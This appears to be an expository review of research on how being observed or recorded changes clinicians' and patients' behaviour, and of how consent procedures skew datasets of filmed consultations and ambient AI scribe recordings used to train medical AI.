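Unannounced standardised patients show most directly what clinicians do when they don't know that anyone is assessing them. These are actors trained to describe the same symptoms and give the same answers to every clinician. After the visit, the actor fills in a checklist of what the clinician asked, examined and prescribed, or the researchers score a hidden sound recording. Because every clinician sees the same case, differences between clinicians cannot be due to some having sicker patients. The researchers also know the right diagnosis, which they often don't with real patients.

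The method works best for symptoms that an actor can describe, such as chest pain or a cough, and is less useful for signs that a doctor has to see or hear, such as a rash or a heart murmur.

*Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews* (Aujla, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies from low- and middle-income countries. In one, researchers in Benin compared 54 visits by standardised patients with 185 visits that an observer openly watched, all for childhood illnesses. Health workers did better in front of the observer by a median of 16.4 percentage points, with differences ranging from −1.7 to 61.1 points.

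The median is close to the jump in Tanzania, but the two kinds of visit in Benin involved different patients. Aujla and colleagues point out that comparing different consultations cannot separate the effect of the measurement method from the effect of differences in patients' symptoms or expectations. If the real children were more obviously ill, for example, health workers might have examined them more thoroughly even without an observer.

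However, *Directly Observed Care* reports similar patterns of care in studies where clinicians knew they were being observed and studies where they did not. The article, which recommends measuring quality with standardised patients and sound recordings made by patients, calls these early results reassuring but says more data is needed. The results also come from comparing separate studies, so differences between the clinics could hide an effect of observation.

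Researchers sometimes cite low scores with standardised patients (actors playing patients) as evidence of the Hawthorne effect without observed visits for comparison. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects* (Hashimoto, Hasdianda and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which staff screened only 15% of the actors for depression and 5% of clinicians cleaned their hands before the examination. These figures don't show how the same clinicians would have behaved with an observer in the room. Some may also have cleaned their hands in the hallway, where the actor could not see them.

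Other researchers compare what clinicians do with what they know. In Arusha, Leonard and Masatu tested 103 clinicians on six cases, including malaria and pneumonia. An actor played the patient, but the clinicians knew it was a test and only described the examinations they would do. Leonard and Masatu report that in earlier similar studies in Delhi and Tanzania, most doctors put far more effort into test cases than into their ordinary patients.

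They also explain that this comparison can mislead, because some doctors may be good at describing an examination and bad at doing it, and the patients in the test may need more questions than the clinic's usual patients. Using an unannounced actor solves the second problem, since researchers can use the same case in the test and in the visit, but it doesn't solve the first. This is a reason to be careful about training AI on acted consultations, which probably contain more complete care than most patients receive.

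### Cameras and sensors that stay

A person who observes for two hours may have a very different effect from permanently installed equipment. The dispenser studies provide some evidence about this, although they weren't designed to test it. In the study by Srigley and colleagues, staff knew that the system counted every press, all day and for months. They still pressed the hallway dispensers about two and a half times as often when an auditor came into view, so permanent monitoring had evidently not kept their use as high as it was when an auditor was present.

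This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a camera on the wall will eventually record ordinary care. But a video shows which staff member skipped an examination or was rude to a patient. A dispenser's counter does not record such behavior, and Rahe and colleagues' system did not identify staff.

*Give Directly-Observed Hand Hygiene Compliance Monitoring a Chance* (2014) is sceptical that automatic monitoring improves hand hygiene for long. It cites anecdotal reports of lasting gains, but little published evidence of them and some evidence that hand hygiene got worse. Most of these systems do not film anyone. Only ten of the 73 studies of automatic or assisted monitoring covered by *Electronic Monitoring Systems for Hand Hygiene* used cameras.

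Colonoscopy offers a cleaner test of recording because the doctor already works from a camera image, so the only change is whether the video is saved. The gastroenterologist Douglas Rex and colleagues recorded colonoscopies first without the doctors' knowledge and then with it. Once the doctors knew, they spent about 49% longer inspecting the bowel, and their technique scored about 31% higher. Every specialist knows to withdraw the instrument slowly during this inspection, but is tempted to hurry when busy.

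The surgeon Marty Makary used this result in a 2013 *JAMA* article to argue that hospitals should record procedures routinely. He also argued that colleagues could learn more from reviewing a video than from a written report. Reactivity, which researchers usually treat as a nuisance, benefits the patient if it makes the doctor look more carefully. The case for recording is strong for procedures with an agreed standard and a patient who is asleep or sedated. It is weaker for a conversation, where the patient may become less candid while the doctor becomes more thorough.

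Feedback seems to do more than observation to make an improvement last. In a New York intensive care unit, Donna Armellino and colleagues pointed cameras at the sinks and dispensers, and remote auditors watched the footage. For the first 16 weeks, staff received no feedback and cleaned their hands on fewer than 10% of the occasions when they should have. The hospital then began displaying the results on the unit in near real time, and the rate rose to over 80% within the next 16 weeks. It stayed high for more than a year. The cameras were running the whole time, so the increase cannot be due to filming alone. The feedback also reminded staff that somebody was watching, so its effect is hard to separate completely from that of being observed.

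Leonard and Masatu's later work in Tanzania fits this explanation. In *Changing health care provider performance through measurement* (2017), they followed 96 clinicians who had repeated contact with a research team over ten weeks. The team measured how well the clinicians followed guidelines and gave them information and encouragement, but no training, equipment or money. Care improved at once, and some gains remained up to 18 months later. In the earlier study, by contrast, the silent observer's effect had mostly faded within a morning or so. The longer programme included much more than watching, and it is not possible to tell which part made the difference.

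However, feedback does not always eliminate the difference between observed and unobserved performance. After years of training, reminders and feedback, staff in the German intensive care unit still cleaned their hands much less when the student was away.

For developers, using recordings to give doctors feedback conflicts with using them to train AI. A clinic that shows doctors their recordings to improve care may well succeed, which will benefit its patients. But the recordings will then show the care given by doctors who receive regular feedback, which differs from usual care at clinics without it.

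Operating-room recorders come closer to continuous recording than most research cameras do. The best known, the OR Black Box, combines video and sound from the room with data from the patient's monitors so that teams can review what went wrong. As in a clinic that records every visit, there are no unrecorded operations for comparison, so the recordings are better for finding errors than for measuring how recording affects the number of errors. Surgical teams can also rarely skip a step that the operation requires, so recording is most likely to change optional behavior, such as reading a safety checklist aloud properly or speaking politely to a junior colleague.

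### Which behaviours change most, and for how long

The largest changes are in quick tasks that clinicians know they should do but often skip. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, written by a group of specialists, similarly attributes the effect on hand hygiene to frequent opportunities, normally low compliance and the ease of complying.

In the German study, staff cleaned their hands more often in front of the student, but used nearly the same amount of sanitiser each time, 2.9 millilitres compared with 2.8. They were already using about the recommended amount, and Rahe and colleagues think they did so almost automatically. The observer affected how often staff cleaned their hands because the decision to do so is easy to neglect.

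In a filmed clinic visit, the equivalent behaviours would probably include measuring blood pressure twice, listening to the chest and asking about smoking. The paediatricians and obstetricians in McCambridge and colleagues' review showed the same contrast between choices and skill. Developers should therefore trust footage less as a measure of how often doctors do routine things than as a measure of how skilfully they do them. Nobody has tested whether this contrast holds across a full filmed consultation, and even a skilled task may go better on camera if the doctor spends longer on it.

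How long the effect lasts is harder to summarise because researchers have measured different things. When an observer leaves, the effect disappears quickly. Rahe and colleagues found that hand hygiene returned to its old level as soon as the student's session ended. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues studied two transplant wards and found about two and a half times as much hand hygiene in the room nearest an auditor. Purssell and colleagues give the hourly rates for this study as 4.1 before the audit, 5.7 during it, 5.6 shortly afterwards and 4.1 an hour later. Staff may have taken a while to notice that the auditor had gone.

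Hospital staff can also take a while to notice that an observer has arrived. In one-hour observation sessions at three American hospitals, staff cleaned their hands on 56.2% of exits from patients' rooms at first, 60.5% after 14 minutes and 66% after 50 minutes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How to improve validity of hand hygiene observation*. The researchers concluded that shorter sessions would be less biased. This is the opposite of the advice to discard the first recordings, probably because the people being observed know different things at the start. A patient who has just signed a consent form is most aware of the camera in the first minute, while a nurse on a busy ward may not notice the auditor until later.

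Neither result shows habituation, in which the reaction fades while the observer is still present. The clearest measurement of habituation is still Leonard and Masatu's estimate of 10 to 15 consultations, based on 12 clinicians and a silent observer. The Ohio doctors also seemed to relax between their first and second observed days, but Goodwin and colleagues could not tell whether they had relaxed completely. In the malaria trial, the effect of exit interviews did not fade steadily over the year. The odds that staff recorded a test result were 20% higher on interview days in the first period, 24% lower in the second and 62% higher in the third.

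Purssell and colleagues looked for hand hygiene studies that let staff get used to being observed before taking the comparison measurements, and found none. A doctor's extra effort would probably fade within days if the camera stayed and the recordings had no consequences. If managers or an AI system regularly commented on the recordings, the Tanzanian and New York results suggest that the extra effort could last for a year or more. All of these measurements concern clinicians, who see the camera far more often than any patient does.

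## Projects and products that now record clinic visits

None of the main projects that film clinic visits for AI has properly tested whether filming changes the visits. The University of Pennsylvania team reports that filming did not change them, but it relies on surveys completed after each visit. The Mayo Clinic team expects patients to get used to the camera. Ambient scribes, which record sound, are used in far more visits than either project films, and interviews with doctors fairly consistently suggest that scribes change how doctors talk.

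### How Observer records a visit

Before filming for Observer, Johnson and colleagues consulted one group of patients and relatives and another of clinic staff. The team had planned to put a head-mounted camera only on the clinician, but the patients suggested that patients wear one too. They also asked for a survey of their own and a $50 gift card that works without a bank account or an email address. The clinicians did not want to review their own recordings because they were uncomfortable seeing themselves on video. They also wanted the team to confirm with them, at first, which patients it would approach, because they worried that new patients might lose trust in the clinic. This may have excluded some patients before anyone asked them to take part.

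On the day of a visit, a research coordinator places a 360-degree camera with several microphones in the room. The coordinator then meets the patient there and, if the patient is willing, helps fit and start a camera on the patient's forehead. The clinician can wear one too. The room camera feeds a Zoom session, which a research assistant monitors from outside. Afterwards, the patient answers a short survey and then receives the gift card, and the clinician gets a card for returning a survey. The team adds the patient's records and a log of how staff used the record system from 24 hours before the visit to 48 hours after.

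Software then removes names from the transcript and audio, alters voices and blurs faces, and a person checks the result. In the first 11 hours of recordings, the software de-identified 91% of the video. The University of Pennsylvania's *Overview of the OBSERVER Project* invites researchers to study "micro-expressions and tone modulations", but blurring faces and altering voices makes these hard to study.

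The team approached 210 patients, of whom 129 (61%) consented. Illness, rescheduling and logistical problems prevented 29 of them from being recorded, which left 100 recorded visits. Thirteen clinicians at four clinics took part, but four of them supplied one visit each and five supplied 75 in total, so an AI system trained on these recordings would mostly learn the habits of those five. The team plans to reach 200 visits by the end of 2026.

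### Five affected visits

Johnson and colleagues write in their abstract that the visit experience was "unaffected by the presence of video recording technology". They base this on survey responses, but their table lists five visits that recording did affect. One clinician had one affected visit out of 21, and another had four out of six.

The overall rate of 5% therefore doesn't represent most of the clinicians. Twelve of them reported an effect in only one of their 94 combined visits, while the thirteenth reported one in most visits. That clinician may have reacted more strongly than the others or been more willing to report it. The team describes the effect as negative but has no details. The same clinician's average satisfaction rating was 4.2 out of 5, above the overall clinician average of 3.94, so good satisfaction scores are weak evidence that recording did no harm.

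In the one positive case, a clinician reminded a medical student always to have the patient's shirt off for the examination. The reminder probably improved the lesson, and perhaps the examination, but it is still reactivity. If the clinician would not have given it without a camera there, the film makes ordinary practice look more careful than it is. A clinician can easily remember this kind of change because it involved saying something. A doctor who listens to the heart for ten seconds longer than usual may not remember it to report it.

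The surveys also asked patients about the recording, but the paper does not separately report how many felt that it affected them. Patients answered while still in the examination room, shortly before the research team gave them a gift card, which may have discouraged complaints.

Johnson and colleagues rely on a 1990 study by Pringle and Stewart-Evans that used an unobtrusive camera, but Observer's equipment is conspicuous. A patient may wear a head-mounted camera, which a stranger has just helped to put on, while talking to a doctor who wears one too. The team also cites evidence that cameras disturb people less than human observers do, but if participants know that an assistant is following the live feed, they know a person is observing them as well as the cameras.

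The head cameras could particularly affect where people look, because they record the wearer's view. A doctor wearing one has an obvious reason to look at the patient instead of the screen. Yet Penn Engineering expects the Observer recordings to show, among other things, how often clinicians look at each. The team could test for this effect by leaving out the head cameras at randomly chosen visits and using the room camera to compare how often doctors face the screen with and without them.

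The project's overview describes an initial focus on collecting telemedicine recordings from earlier Penn studies. In a video appointment, the patient and doctor are already on camera, so recording adds only the knowledge that someone will keep the video. Comparing recorded and unrecorded video appointments could therefore separate worry about later viewers from the strangeness of having a camera in the room, though it would not show how people react to wearing a camera.

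### Mayo's 360-degree camera

The Mayo Clinic project uses much less equipment. One consumer camera, on a small tabletop stand at least two and a half feet from the patient and clinician, films the whole room. The version of the protocol published in 2026 specifies "concealed" placement, although staff tell everyone about the camera.

By August 2025, 35 of 36 eligible clinicians and 212 of 281 eligible patients had consented, and the team had complete recordings of 162 visits. Brito repeats these interim figures in the 2026 version, which describes data collection as still under way in December 2025. Complete recordings covered 76% of the visits with consent, below the target of more than 90%. The camera sometimes shut down, objects blocked its view, and batteries ran out. Batteries are probably more likely to run out during long visits, so complicated visits may be overrepresented among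 the missing recordings.

To take part, patients must be adults who speak English without an interpreter, have no cognitive impairment and are mainly responsible for managing their own care. A man whose daughter manages his insulin, for example, would be ineligible. Staff also do not record a visit if a child is in the room. These rules protect people who may be unable to consent, but they also exclude conversations in which relatives do much of the talking. An AI system trained on the recordings would therefore have little chance to learn how doctors handle those conversations.

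Brito's main answer to reactivity is that patients should get used to the camera because the project follows them over repeated visits. This is reasonable, but the published protocol reports no test of it. The interim results cover 212 patients and 212 visits, which suggests one visit per patient. The patient survey in Brito's earlier preprint covers empathy, hurry and the burden of treatment, but not the camera. The team plans to report results separately for new and follow-up visits, but this would not show whether patients had got used to the camera, because follow-up visits have different purposes and patients know their doctors better by then.

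Patients can also decline recording at any visit, and their refusals could make it look as though people are getting used to the camera. Suppose 20 out of 100 patients feel uneasy on camera at their first visit, and 10 of them refuse the next time. Ten of the remaining 90 are uneasy, so the share has fallen from 20% to 11% even though nobody has got used to being recorded. To rule this out, the team would have to compare the same patients' first and later visits and check whether those who went on to refuse had behaved differently from the start.

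Even the clinicians had little time to get used to filming. The 212 visits average about six for each of the 35 clinicians, spread over some eight months, whereas Leonard and Masatu's clinicians needed 10 to 15 consecutive consultations to adjust. At Penn, only five of the 13 clinicians had more than ten recorded visits.

### Bristol's One in a Million archive

*The 'One in a Million' study* (Jepson, Salisbury and colleagues, 2017) describes an archive of 327 consultations with 23 general practitioners (GPs), recorded in the west of England in 2014 and 2015. The researchers approached consecutive patients over two or three half-day sessions per doctor, which gave doctors less chance to choose who took part. Patients could also agree to be recorded in sound only, and 20 of the recordings have no picture.

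| Project | Clinicians | Patients approached | Patients who consented | Visits recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | 13 | 210 | 129 (61%) | 100 |
| Mayo Clinic, to August 2025 | 35 | 281 | 212 (75%) | 162 |
| One in a Million | 23 | 421 | 334 (79%) | 327 |

The Mayo and Bristol figures count only eligible patients. In Bristol, the team also approached 64 people who turned out to be ineligible, for example because they were under 18 or did not speak English fluently.

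Of the 334 patients who consented, 300 let other researchers use their data, subject to ethical approval. Studies of particular problems have far fewer recordings to use. *Exploring how patients respond to GP recommendations for mental health treatment* found 52 usable consultations about anxiety, depression or stress among the 300. *Agreement between patient's description of abdominal symptoms of possible upper gastrointestinal cancer*, which compared what patients said with what GPs wrote, requested 84. With numbers this small, losing ten frank conversations about depression could noticeably change what a system learns about it.

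The archive has no unfilmed consultations for comparison. Ten of its 12 practices train new GPs, and British GP training has long made heavy use of filmed consultations, so these doctors may behave more naturally on camera than most would. But the way they consult may be less typical.

Other researchers record only sound. In *Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients*, clinicians recorded home visits for research on detecting cognitive problems from speech. Most reported communicating as usual, but some said recording encouraged them to "slow down" and "pay extra attention to detail". Others made more effort to draw patients into conversation. This could affect the research, because a patient may speak more, or more fluently, to a nurse who is trying to keep the conversation going.

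### How widely scribes listen, and what they keep

Ambient scribes are used much more widely than research cameras. According to *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, introduced one to more than 7,000 physicians. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* describes the use of ambient scribes in primary care, hospital outpatient departments and specialist clinics.

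Ambient scribes don't record every visit, because many doctors turn them on and off. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*. Two used a scribe in every visit and nine in most. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, a Dutch study by van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), several GPs occasionally forgot to start the scribe, particularly in urgent or complex cases. Such visits could be missing from a scribe's data even though nobody refused to be recorded.

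Products differ in whether they keep recordings. The Dutch scribe did not store sound, transcripts or notes. A Singapore hospital's own scribe did not keep recordings either, which is partly why the hospital did not require patients' explicit consent (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*). A doctor in New York recalled the product team saying it would keep data for up to a year and study the transcripts to improve the technology (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025, *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*).

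Text can be valuable to a developer even without the audio. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) analysed 71,173 note sections, each in the AI scribe's draft and the clinician's final version. A developer could use such pairs to train a scribe to use the wording clinicians prefer, but the pairs would not show what patients said or chose not to say.

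### Changes in how doctors look and talk

The randomised trials of scribes provide little evidence about how scribes affect conversation. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* describes a trial in which 238 physicians used one of two scribes or worked as usual, and those with scribes reported lower workloads and less exhaustion. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* reports the results of three trials, which also concern burnout, workload, errors and time spent on notes. To learn how scribes affect what people say, researchers have mostly watched visits and interviewed doctors.

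Tan and colleagues had observers sit in on 169 consultations with nine experienced scribe users in Singapore. Doctors looked at the patient for 77.1% of the consultation with the scribe and 69.6% without it. After adjusting for differences between doctors, the gain was 7.4 percentage points, with an interval from 1.9 to 13.0. Consultation length did not change significantly. The doctors chose which clinic session to use the scribe in, so some of the gain could come from differences between sessions.

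Most of this change probably comes from doctors being able to look up when they no longer have to type, rather than from reactivity. Clinicians at six American health systems also reported paying more attention to patients after 30 days with a scribe, according to *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*. But most of the Dutch patients noticed no difference, and almost all the Dutch GPs said they had barely typed during consultations before. The effect of a scribe on eye contact therefore seems to depend on how much the doctor used to type.

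Speaking for the microphone is a clearer case of reactivity. When a patient points to a sore knee, one doctor in Huang and colleagues' Toronto study replies, "Oh, right there on your medial left knee." Some doctors in that study also summarised the whole conversation aloud at the end of the visit. Ten clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* also described putting patients' gestures into words, and one narrated a rectal examination step by step.

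Patients may benefit when clinicians speak aloud more during visits. A New York doctor who felt "forced to speak out loud a lot" thought it was probably for the better, because patients otherwise don't know whether the examination has found anything wrong. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England, some clinicians thought explaining their reasoning aloud was good practice, while others found that it disrupted how they normally talked to patients.

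Doctors will probably keep up this habit, whereas the extra effort they make in front of a silent observer fades. A doctor who describes the knee aloud gets a better draft note, and one who forgets has to correct it, so doctors have a reason to keep talking. Their descriptions may be useful for training another scribe, since doctors will speak the same way when they use it. But a system trained on these descriptions to learn how doctors normally examine patients would greatly overestimate how much they say aloud without a scribe.

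Doctors also avoid saying some things that they would have typed. One Toronto doctor found a lump and told the patient that it needed further investigation, and only later wrote that the mass was large, fixed to the chest and concerning. The recording therefore leaves out the most important part of the doctor's reasoning. A scribe trained to turn such recordings into finished notes might learn to add alarming details of its own, because the correct notes contain findings that nobody mentioned.

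Van Linschoten and colleagues compared notes from 264 consultations before GPs started using the scribe with notes from 271 afterwards. The later notes contained about 20% fewer examination findings and measurements, even though GPs could add them by hand. The researchers think GPs did not describe the examination aloud in enough detail and then put less effort into completing a note that was already mostly written.

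These products could reduce or increase small talk. One Dutch GP chatted less because digressions made the summaries less accurate. A doctor in Toronto, who previously couldn't chat and type at once, had more time to "schmooze".

### What patients leave out when a scribe is listening

Seven of the 17 Toronto doctors described patients who seemed to hold back because of the scribe or asked not to have it on. One man did not want a sensitive problem recorded even after the doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the man did not want anyone else forming an opinion or writing a note about him.

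Lawrence and colleagues surveyed 103 patients who had experience of a scribe. For a routine physical examination, 63% expected to behave as usual. But 35% said they would be more likely to censor what they said about mental health, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illicit activity. These are predictions, and people may be more open with a doctor they trust than they expect. The sample was also young and well educated, with an average age of 37. Still, the order of the topics is plausible, and the figures are high enough that a developer should not assume that patients discuss these subjects normally with a scribe present.

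The Dutch results are more reassuring. Van Linschoten and colleagues interviewed 48 patients after consultations with a scribe, and most said they did not feel inhibited about sensitive topics. A few who already found it hard to talk about psychological problems thought the scribe might make it slightly harder.

What patients knew may explain the difference between the two studies better than nationality does. Most of the Dutch patients had not noticed the microphone during the consultation, and some of the GPs said they usually did not explain the tool because it took too long. The Dutch patients may therefore have spoken naturally partly because they had not thought about the scribe. If so, patients would be more guarded at a clinic that explained it more carefully.

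Clinicians sometimes decide to keep sensitive visits out of the data. One Toronto doctor usually did not mention the scribe in very sensitive appointments if the patient had not encountered it before, to avoid adding to the patient's stress. Some New York clinicians relied on a "gut feeling" about which patients would dislike it. In *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health*, one clinician would probably not use a scribe with patients who have delusions about listening devices. Another was at first selective about which patients with eating disorders to ask, but then found that the scribe was not a barrier.

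This is consent selection without a refusal, so it would not appear in a log of refusals. But a visit without a scribe still produces a note and a diagnosis, so a health system could compare diagnoses from visits with and without the scribe to find which problems the scribe seldom records. The comparison would not show what patients left out while the scribe was on.

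## Which patients refuse to be recorded, and how the asking affects them

Patients who see a doctor about their mental health or an intimate part of the body refuse recording more often than others. How staff ask matters at least as much as the reason for the visit. Across published studies of filmed consultations, the share of patients who did not take part varied from 0% to 83%, and differences between the patients can hardly explain a range that wide.

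### Which problems keep patients off camera

The most detailed figures come from a general practice in Bedford, England, in the early 1980s. Five doctors each kept a camera in the consulting room for ten days to three weeks, while Martin and Martin noted every refusal and each patient's main problem. Patients refused filming in 86 of 637 consultations (13.5%).

| Main problem | Visits | Refused | Share of all visits | Share of recorded visits |
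|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 10 | 6 (60%) | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Pelvic or perineal | 46 | 17 (37%) | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| Anxiety or depression | 40 | 13 (33%) | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| Contraceptive or reproductive | 50 | 13 (26%) | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Everything else | 491 | 37 (8%) | 77.1% | 82.4% |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts, and the bottom row assumes that no visit appears under two problems. In 1,000 recorded visits, a developer would find about 49 for anxiety or depression instead of 63, and about 7 for breast problems instead of 16. The breast figure is very uncertain because it comes from ten patients. Six of them refused, which is compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

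The loss of anxiety and depression visits looks modest, but the 14 missing visits probably differ from the 49 that remain, so the loss may do more harm than its size suggests. When researchers in Leicestershire compared 462 adults who agreed to filming with 76 who refused, the GPs thought those who refused were more distressed or embarrassed. Patients with a mental health problem had 2.5 times the odds of refusing that other patients had (interval 1.4 to 4.6). If 13% of other patients refuse, about 27% of patients with a mental health problem would. The Bedford counts give an odds ratio of about 3.5, which agrees fairly well with the Leicestershire result.

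In *Refusal of videorecording* (1997), a research assistant gave patients in the waiting room a short questionnaire and then asked them about filming. Patients who openly brought a psychological problem to the GP were more likely to refuse. Being identified as distressed by the GP or the questionnaire also predicted refusal, but less well.

Depressed patients who come about backache are therefore more likely to stay in the data than those who come about their depression. An AI system trained on these recordings would have plenty of examples of patients whose distress is never mentioned, but too few of doctors and patients discussing distress.

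Even without a camera, some patients are more likely than others to refuse. When a community practice asked 15,997 patients to let researchers use their written records, only 3.6% refused, but patients who came about their mental health were again among the most likely to refuse.

Patients often refuse because of the reason for a particular visit rather than an objection to filming in general. Of the 28 Bedford patients who refused and returned a questionnaire, 61% said they would have agreed if they had come about something else. Many (68%) worried about other people watching them talk about their problems, and 39% felt they could not confide in the doctor on camera. The same woman might agree to filming when she has a sprained ankle and refuse when she has found a lump. A developer who checks only whether the dataset has the right mix of people would not notice that sensitive visits are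 underrepresented.

Some patients also try to avoid being asked. Among those who refused, 29% had tried to avoid the doctor with the camera, compared with 3% of those who agreed. Patients who succeed are not asked for consent, so they do not appear in a log of refusals.

### Forms and spoken requests

Among Bedford patients, 20% of those given a consent form refused to be recorded, compared with 3% of those the doctor asked in person. The receptionist handed out the form, which said that the doctor would use the recordings to improve care, for teaching and for research, and that only medical people would see them. Patients ticked a box and gave the form to the doctor. The others first heard about the camera in the consulting room, where the doctor explained it and asked whether they minded.

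These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because three of the doctors used only forms and two of those three had the highest refusal rates in the practice. For the two doctors who used both methods, the combined refusal rates were 15% with forms and 3% with spoken requests, which is still more than a fourfold difference. However, both doctors used forms first, so something else may have changed between the two periods.

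One plausible explanation is that a form makes people warier, because it gives them time to think and makes filming look like something that needs a signature. Another is that a spoken request wins agreement from people who would rather refuse but can't easily say so to a doctor who is about to examine them. Doctors in New York recently described both effects to Lawrence and colleagues. One felt that with AI scribes "the asking in itself causes suspicion", while another asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?"

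Questionnaires from 233 Bedford patients who agreed to filming suggest that most were relaxed. During the consultation, 78% forgot about the camera, and only 5% thought it affected how the doctor treated them. But 16% said it made them less willing to talk about embarrassing matters. The answers varied with how staff had asked for consent and where patients filled in the questionnaire.

| Effect of the camera | After a form (143) | After a spoken request (90) | Answered at the surgery (103) | Answered at home (130) |
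|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less willing to raise embarrassing matters | 22% | 7% | 9% | 22% |
| Nervous | 16% | 4% | 6% | 15% |
| Consultation less confidential | 27% | 13% | 18% | 23% |

Patients whose doctors asked them aloud reported less unease on camera than patients given a form, on all three questions. This favours the idea that forms make people warier. If spoken requests mainly drew in reluctant people, the patients asked aloud should have been more uneasy.

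The true difference may be larger than the table suggests. Martin and Martin handed out questionnaires at the surgery for the first third of the recording period and posted them after that. Spoken requests for consent began only halfway through. If the practice kept to this schedule, everyone who answered at the surgery had signed a form, and the 130 who answered at home were 90 people asked aloud and 40 who had signed. Subtracting one column of the table from another then shows that about 22 of those 40, or roughly half, were less willing to raise embarrassing matters, compared with 7% of those who were asked aloud and answered at home.

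The paper does not report this split, and 40 people are too few for a precise figure. Part of the difference could also come from the doctors, since Dr C made most of the spoken requests and only 9% of Dr C's patients reported being less willing, compared with 44% of Dr E's. Still, the calculation suggests that the 9% from the surgery is a poor guide to how patients felt, because people who had signed the same form gave very different answers at home.

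The pressure explanation is weaker but still possible. Only 57% of people sent a questionnaire by post completed it, and patients too polite to refuse a doctor may also be too polite to complain afterwards. Patients asked aloud were also less likely to say they understood why the doctor was recording (84%, compared with 93% after a form), so some may have been at ease because they knew less. I suspect each explanation is right about different patients.

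In Bedford, the method that gave patients more time and information lost more visits, and the patients who were recorded were more guarded. The quick request produced a fuller and apparently more natural dataset, but gave developers less assurance that everyone in it wanted to be recorded.

### From consenting to volunteering

Two doctors at a semi-rural practice in Scotland tried to remove almost all pressure on patients to agree to filming. They first left explanatory letters in the waiting area and asked patients who returned to reception whether they would like to be filmed later. In a second study, they handed patients a letter inviting them to volunteer. Few did, and the doctors questioned whether the more coercive methods behind other studies' high consent rates were proper.

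Critics replied that volunteering takes effort and is different from agreeing, so a patient who did not mind being filmed might still not act on the letter. The doctors had also not checked whether patients read or understood it. Two of the critics, who were filming consultations themselves, gave patients written information and a consent form and had a researcher available to answer questions. About 80% of their patients agreed.

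| How patients were asked | Patients or visits | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor asked aloud, Bedford | 243 | 97% |
| Form from the receptionist, Bedford | 394 | 80% |
| Written information, form and researcher on hand | over 800 | about 80% |
| Letter in the waiting area, then a question at reception, Scotland | 273 | 22% |
| Letter inviting volunteers, Scotland | 830 | 6% |

The critics are right that the 6% figure does not measure how many patients object to filming, nor does the 97% figure measure how many are happy with it. The current projects fall between these extremes. Johnson and colleagues contacted patients before the day of the visit and 61% agreed, while Brito's staff asked in the examination room and 75% agreed. This fits the idea that people refuse more often when they have longer to think, though the projects also differed in their equipment and patients.

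A consent rate also depends on which patients researchers count. In *Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients*, 54 of 55 eligible patients agreed to let the team record home visits, but those 54 were 22% of the 246 people the team had tried to telephone. The team could not reach 40 people, and 135 declined to join, mostly because of poor health or lack of interest. Ten mentioned scepticism about research, AI or audio recording.

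### What patients agree to when AI is involved

Patients seem less likely to agree to AI recording as they learn more about it. Lawrence and colleagues asked 103 patients in New York whether they would consent to an AI scribe. After a brief description, 84 (82%) said they would, but the number fell to 57 (55%) when the description included details about the AI features, data storage and corporate involvement.

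The longer description added all the details at once, so the survey cannot show which one put people off. Sharing data with the company behind the scribe is a likely reason, because 61 of the 103 patients did not want the company to have their data. But 57 people agreed when given the longer description, so at least 15 must have agreed despite that objection. Nearly all the patients thought it was important to know how the audio would be used, where it would go and who could listen to it.

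Three other surveys asked patients about scribes but did not vary how much information they were given. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* (Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of patients in California before their health system introduced a scribe. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* draws on questionnaires that patients filled in in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic. *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* reports the views of Stanford patients who had just had a visit with a scribe.

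| Survey | People | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, before introduction | 1,893 | 48% expected a good effect on the visit | 19% expected a bad one |
| English fracture clinic | 54 | 48% likely to opt in | 24% unlikely |
| Stanford, after a visit with a scribe | 2,202 | 74% would want it again | 19% would not |

Roughly a fifth to a quarter of patients in each survey opposed the scribe, though the questions differed. The California survey described a device that listens and writes notes for the doctor to review, but did not mention storage or an outside company. Leiserowitz and colleagues might well have found more opposition with a fuller description. However, only about a fifth of the patients they invited completed the survey, and people with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

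Actual refusals can be far rarer. Kaiser Permanente has reported that fewer than 0.5% of patients refused its scribe when staff followed a standard procedure for telling them about it, such as a sign or a spoken explanation. Many people who would rather not be recorded probably say nothing when recording is the default, though Kaiser's patients may instead be unusually keen on scribes. At Stanford, 19% of patients did not want the scribe again after a visit with one.

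When a clinic asks carefully for consent, some patients who are reluctant to be recorded will refuse, and their absence skews the data (consent selection). They stay in the data if the clinic relies on a sign instead, but they may say less during the visit (reactivity). At the fracture clinic, 30% of patients said they would be less open about their concerns with an AI scribe listening.

Many patients want to be asked more carefully. In California, 43% wanted to hear about the scribe when they made the appointment, and at the fracture clinic 44% wanted staff to ask for consent every time. If the Bedford results are a guide, more patients would refuse if clinics followed these wishes.

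At the fracture clinic, a doctor's recommendation would make 35% of patients more likely to agree and 11% less likely, and would make no difference to the rest. When asked what would make them more comfortable, patients most often chose assurances about data protection.

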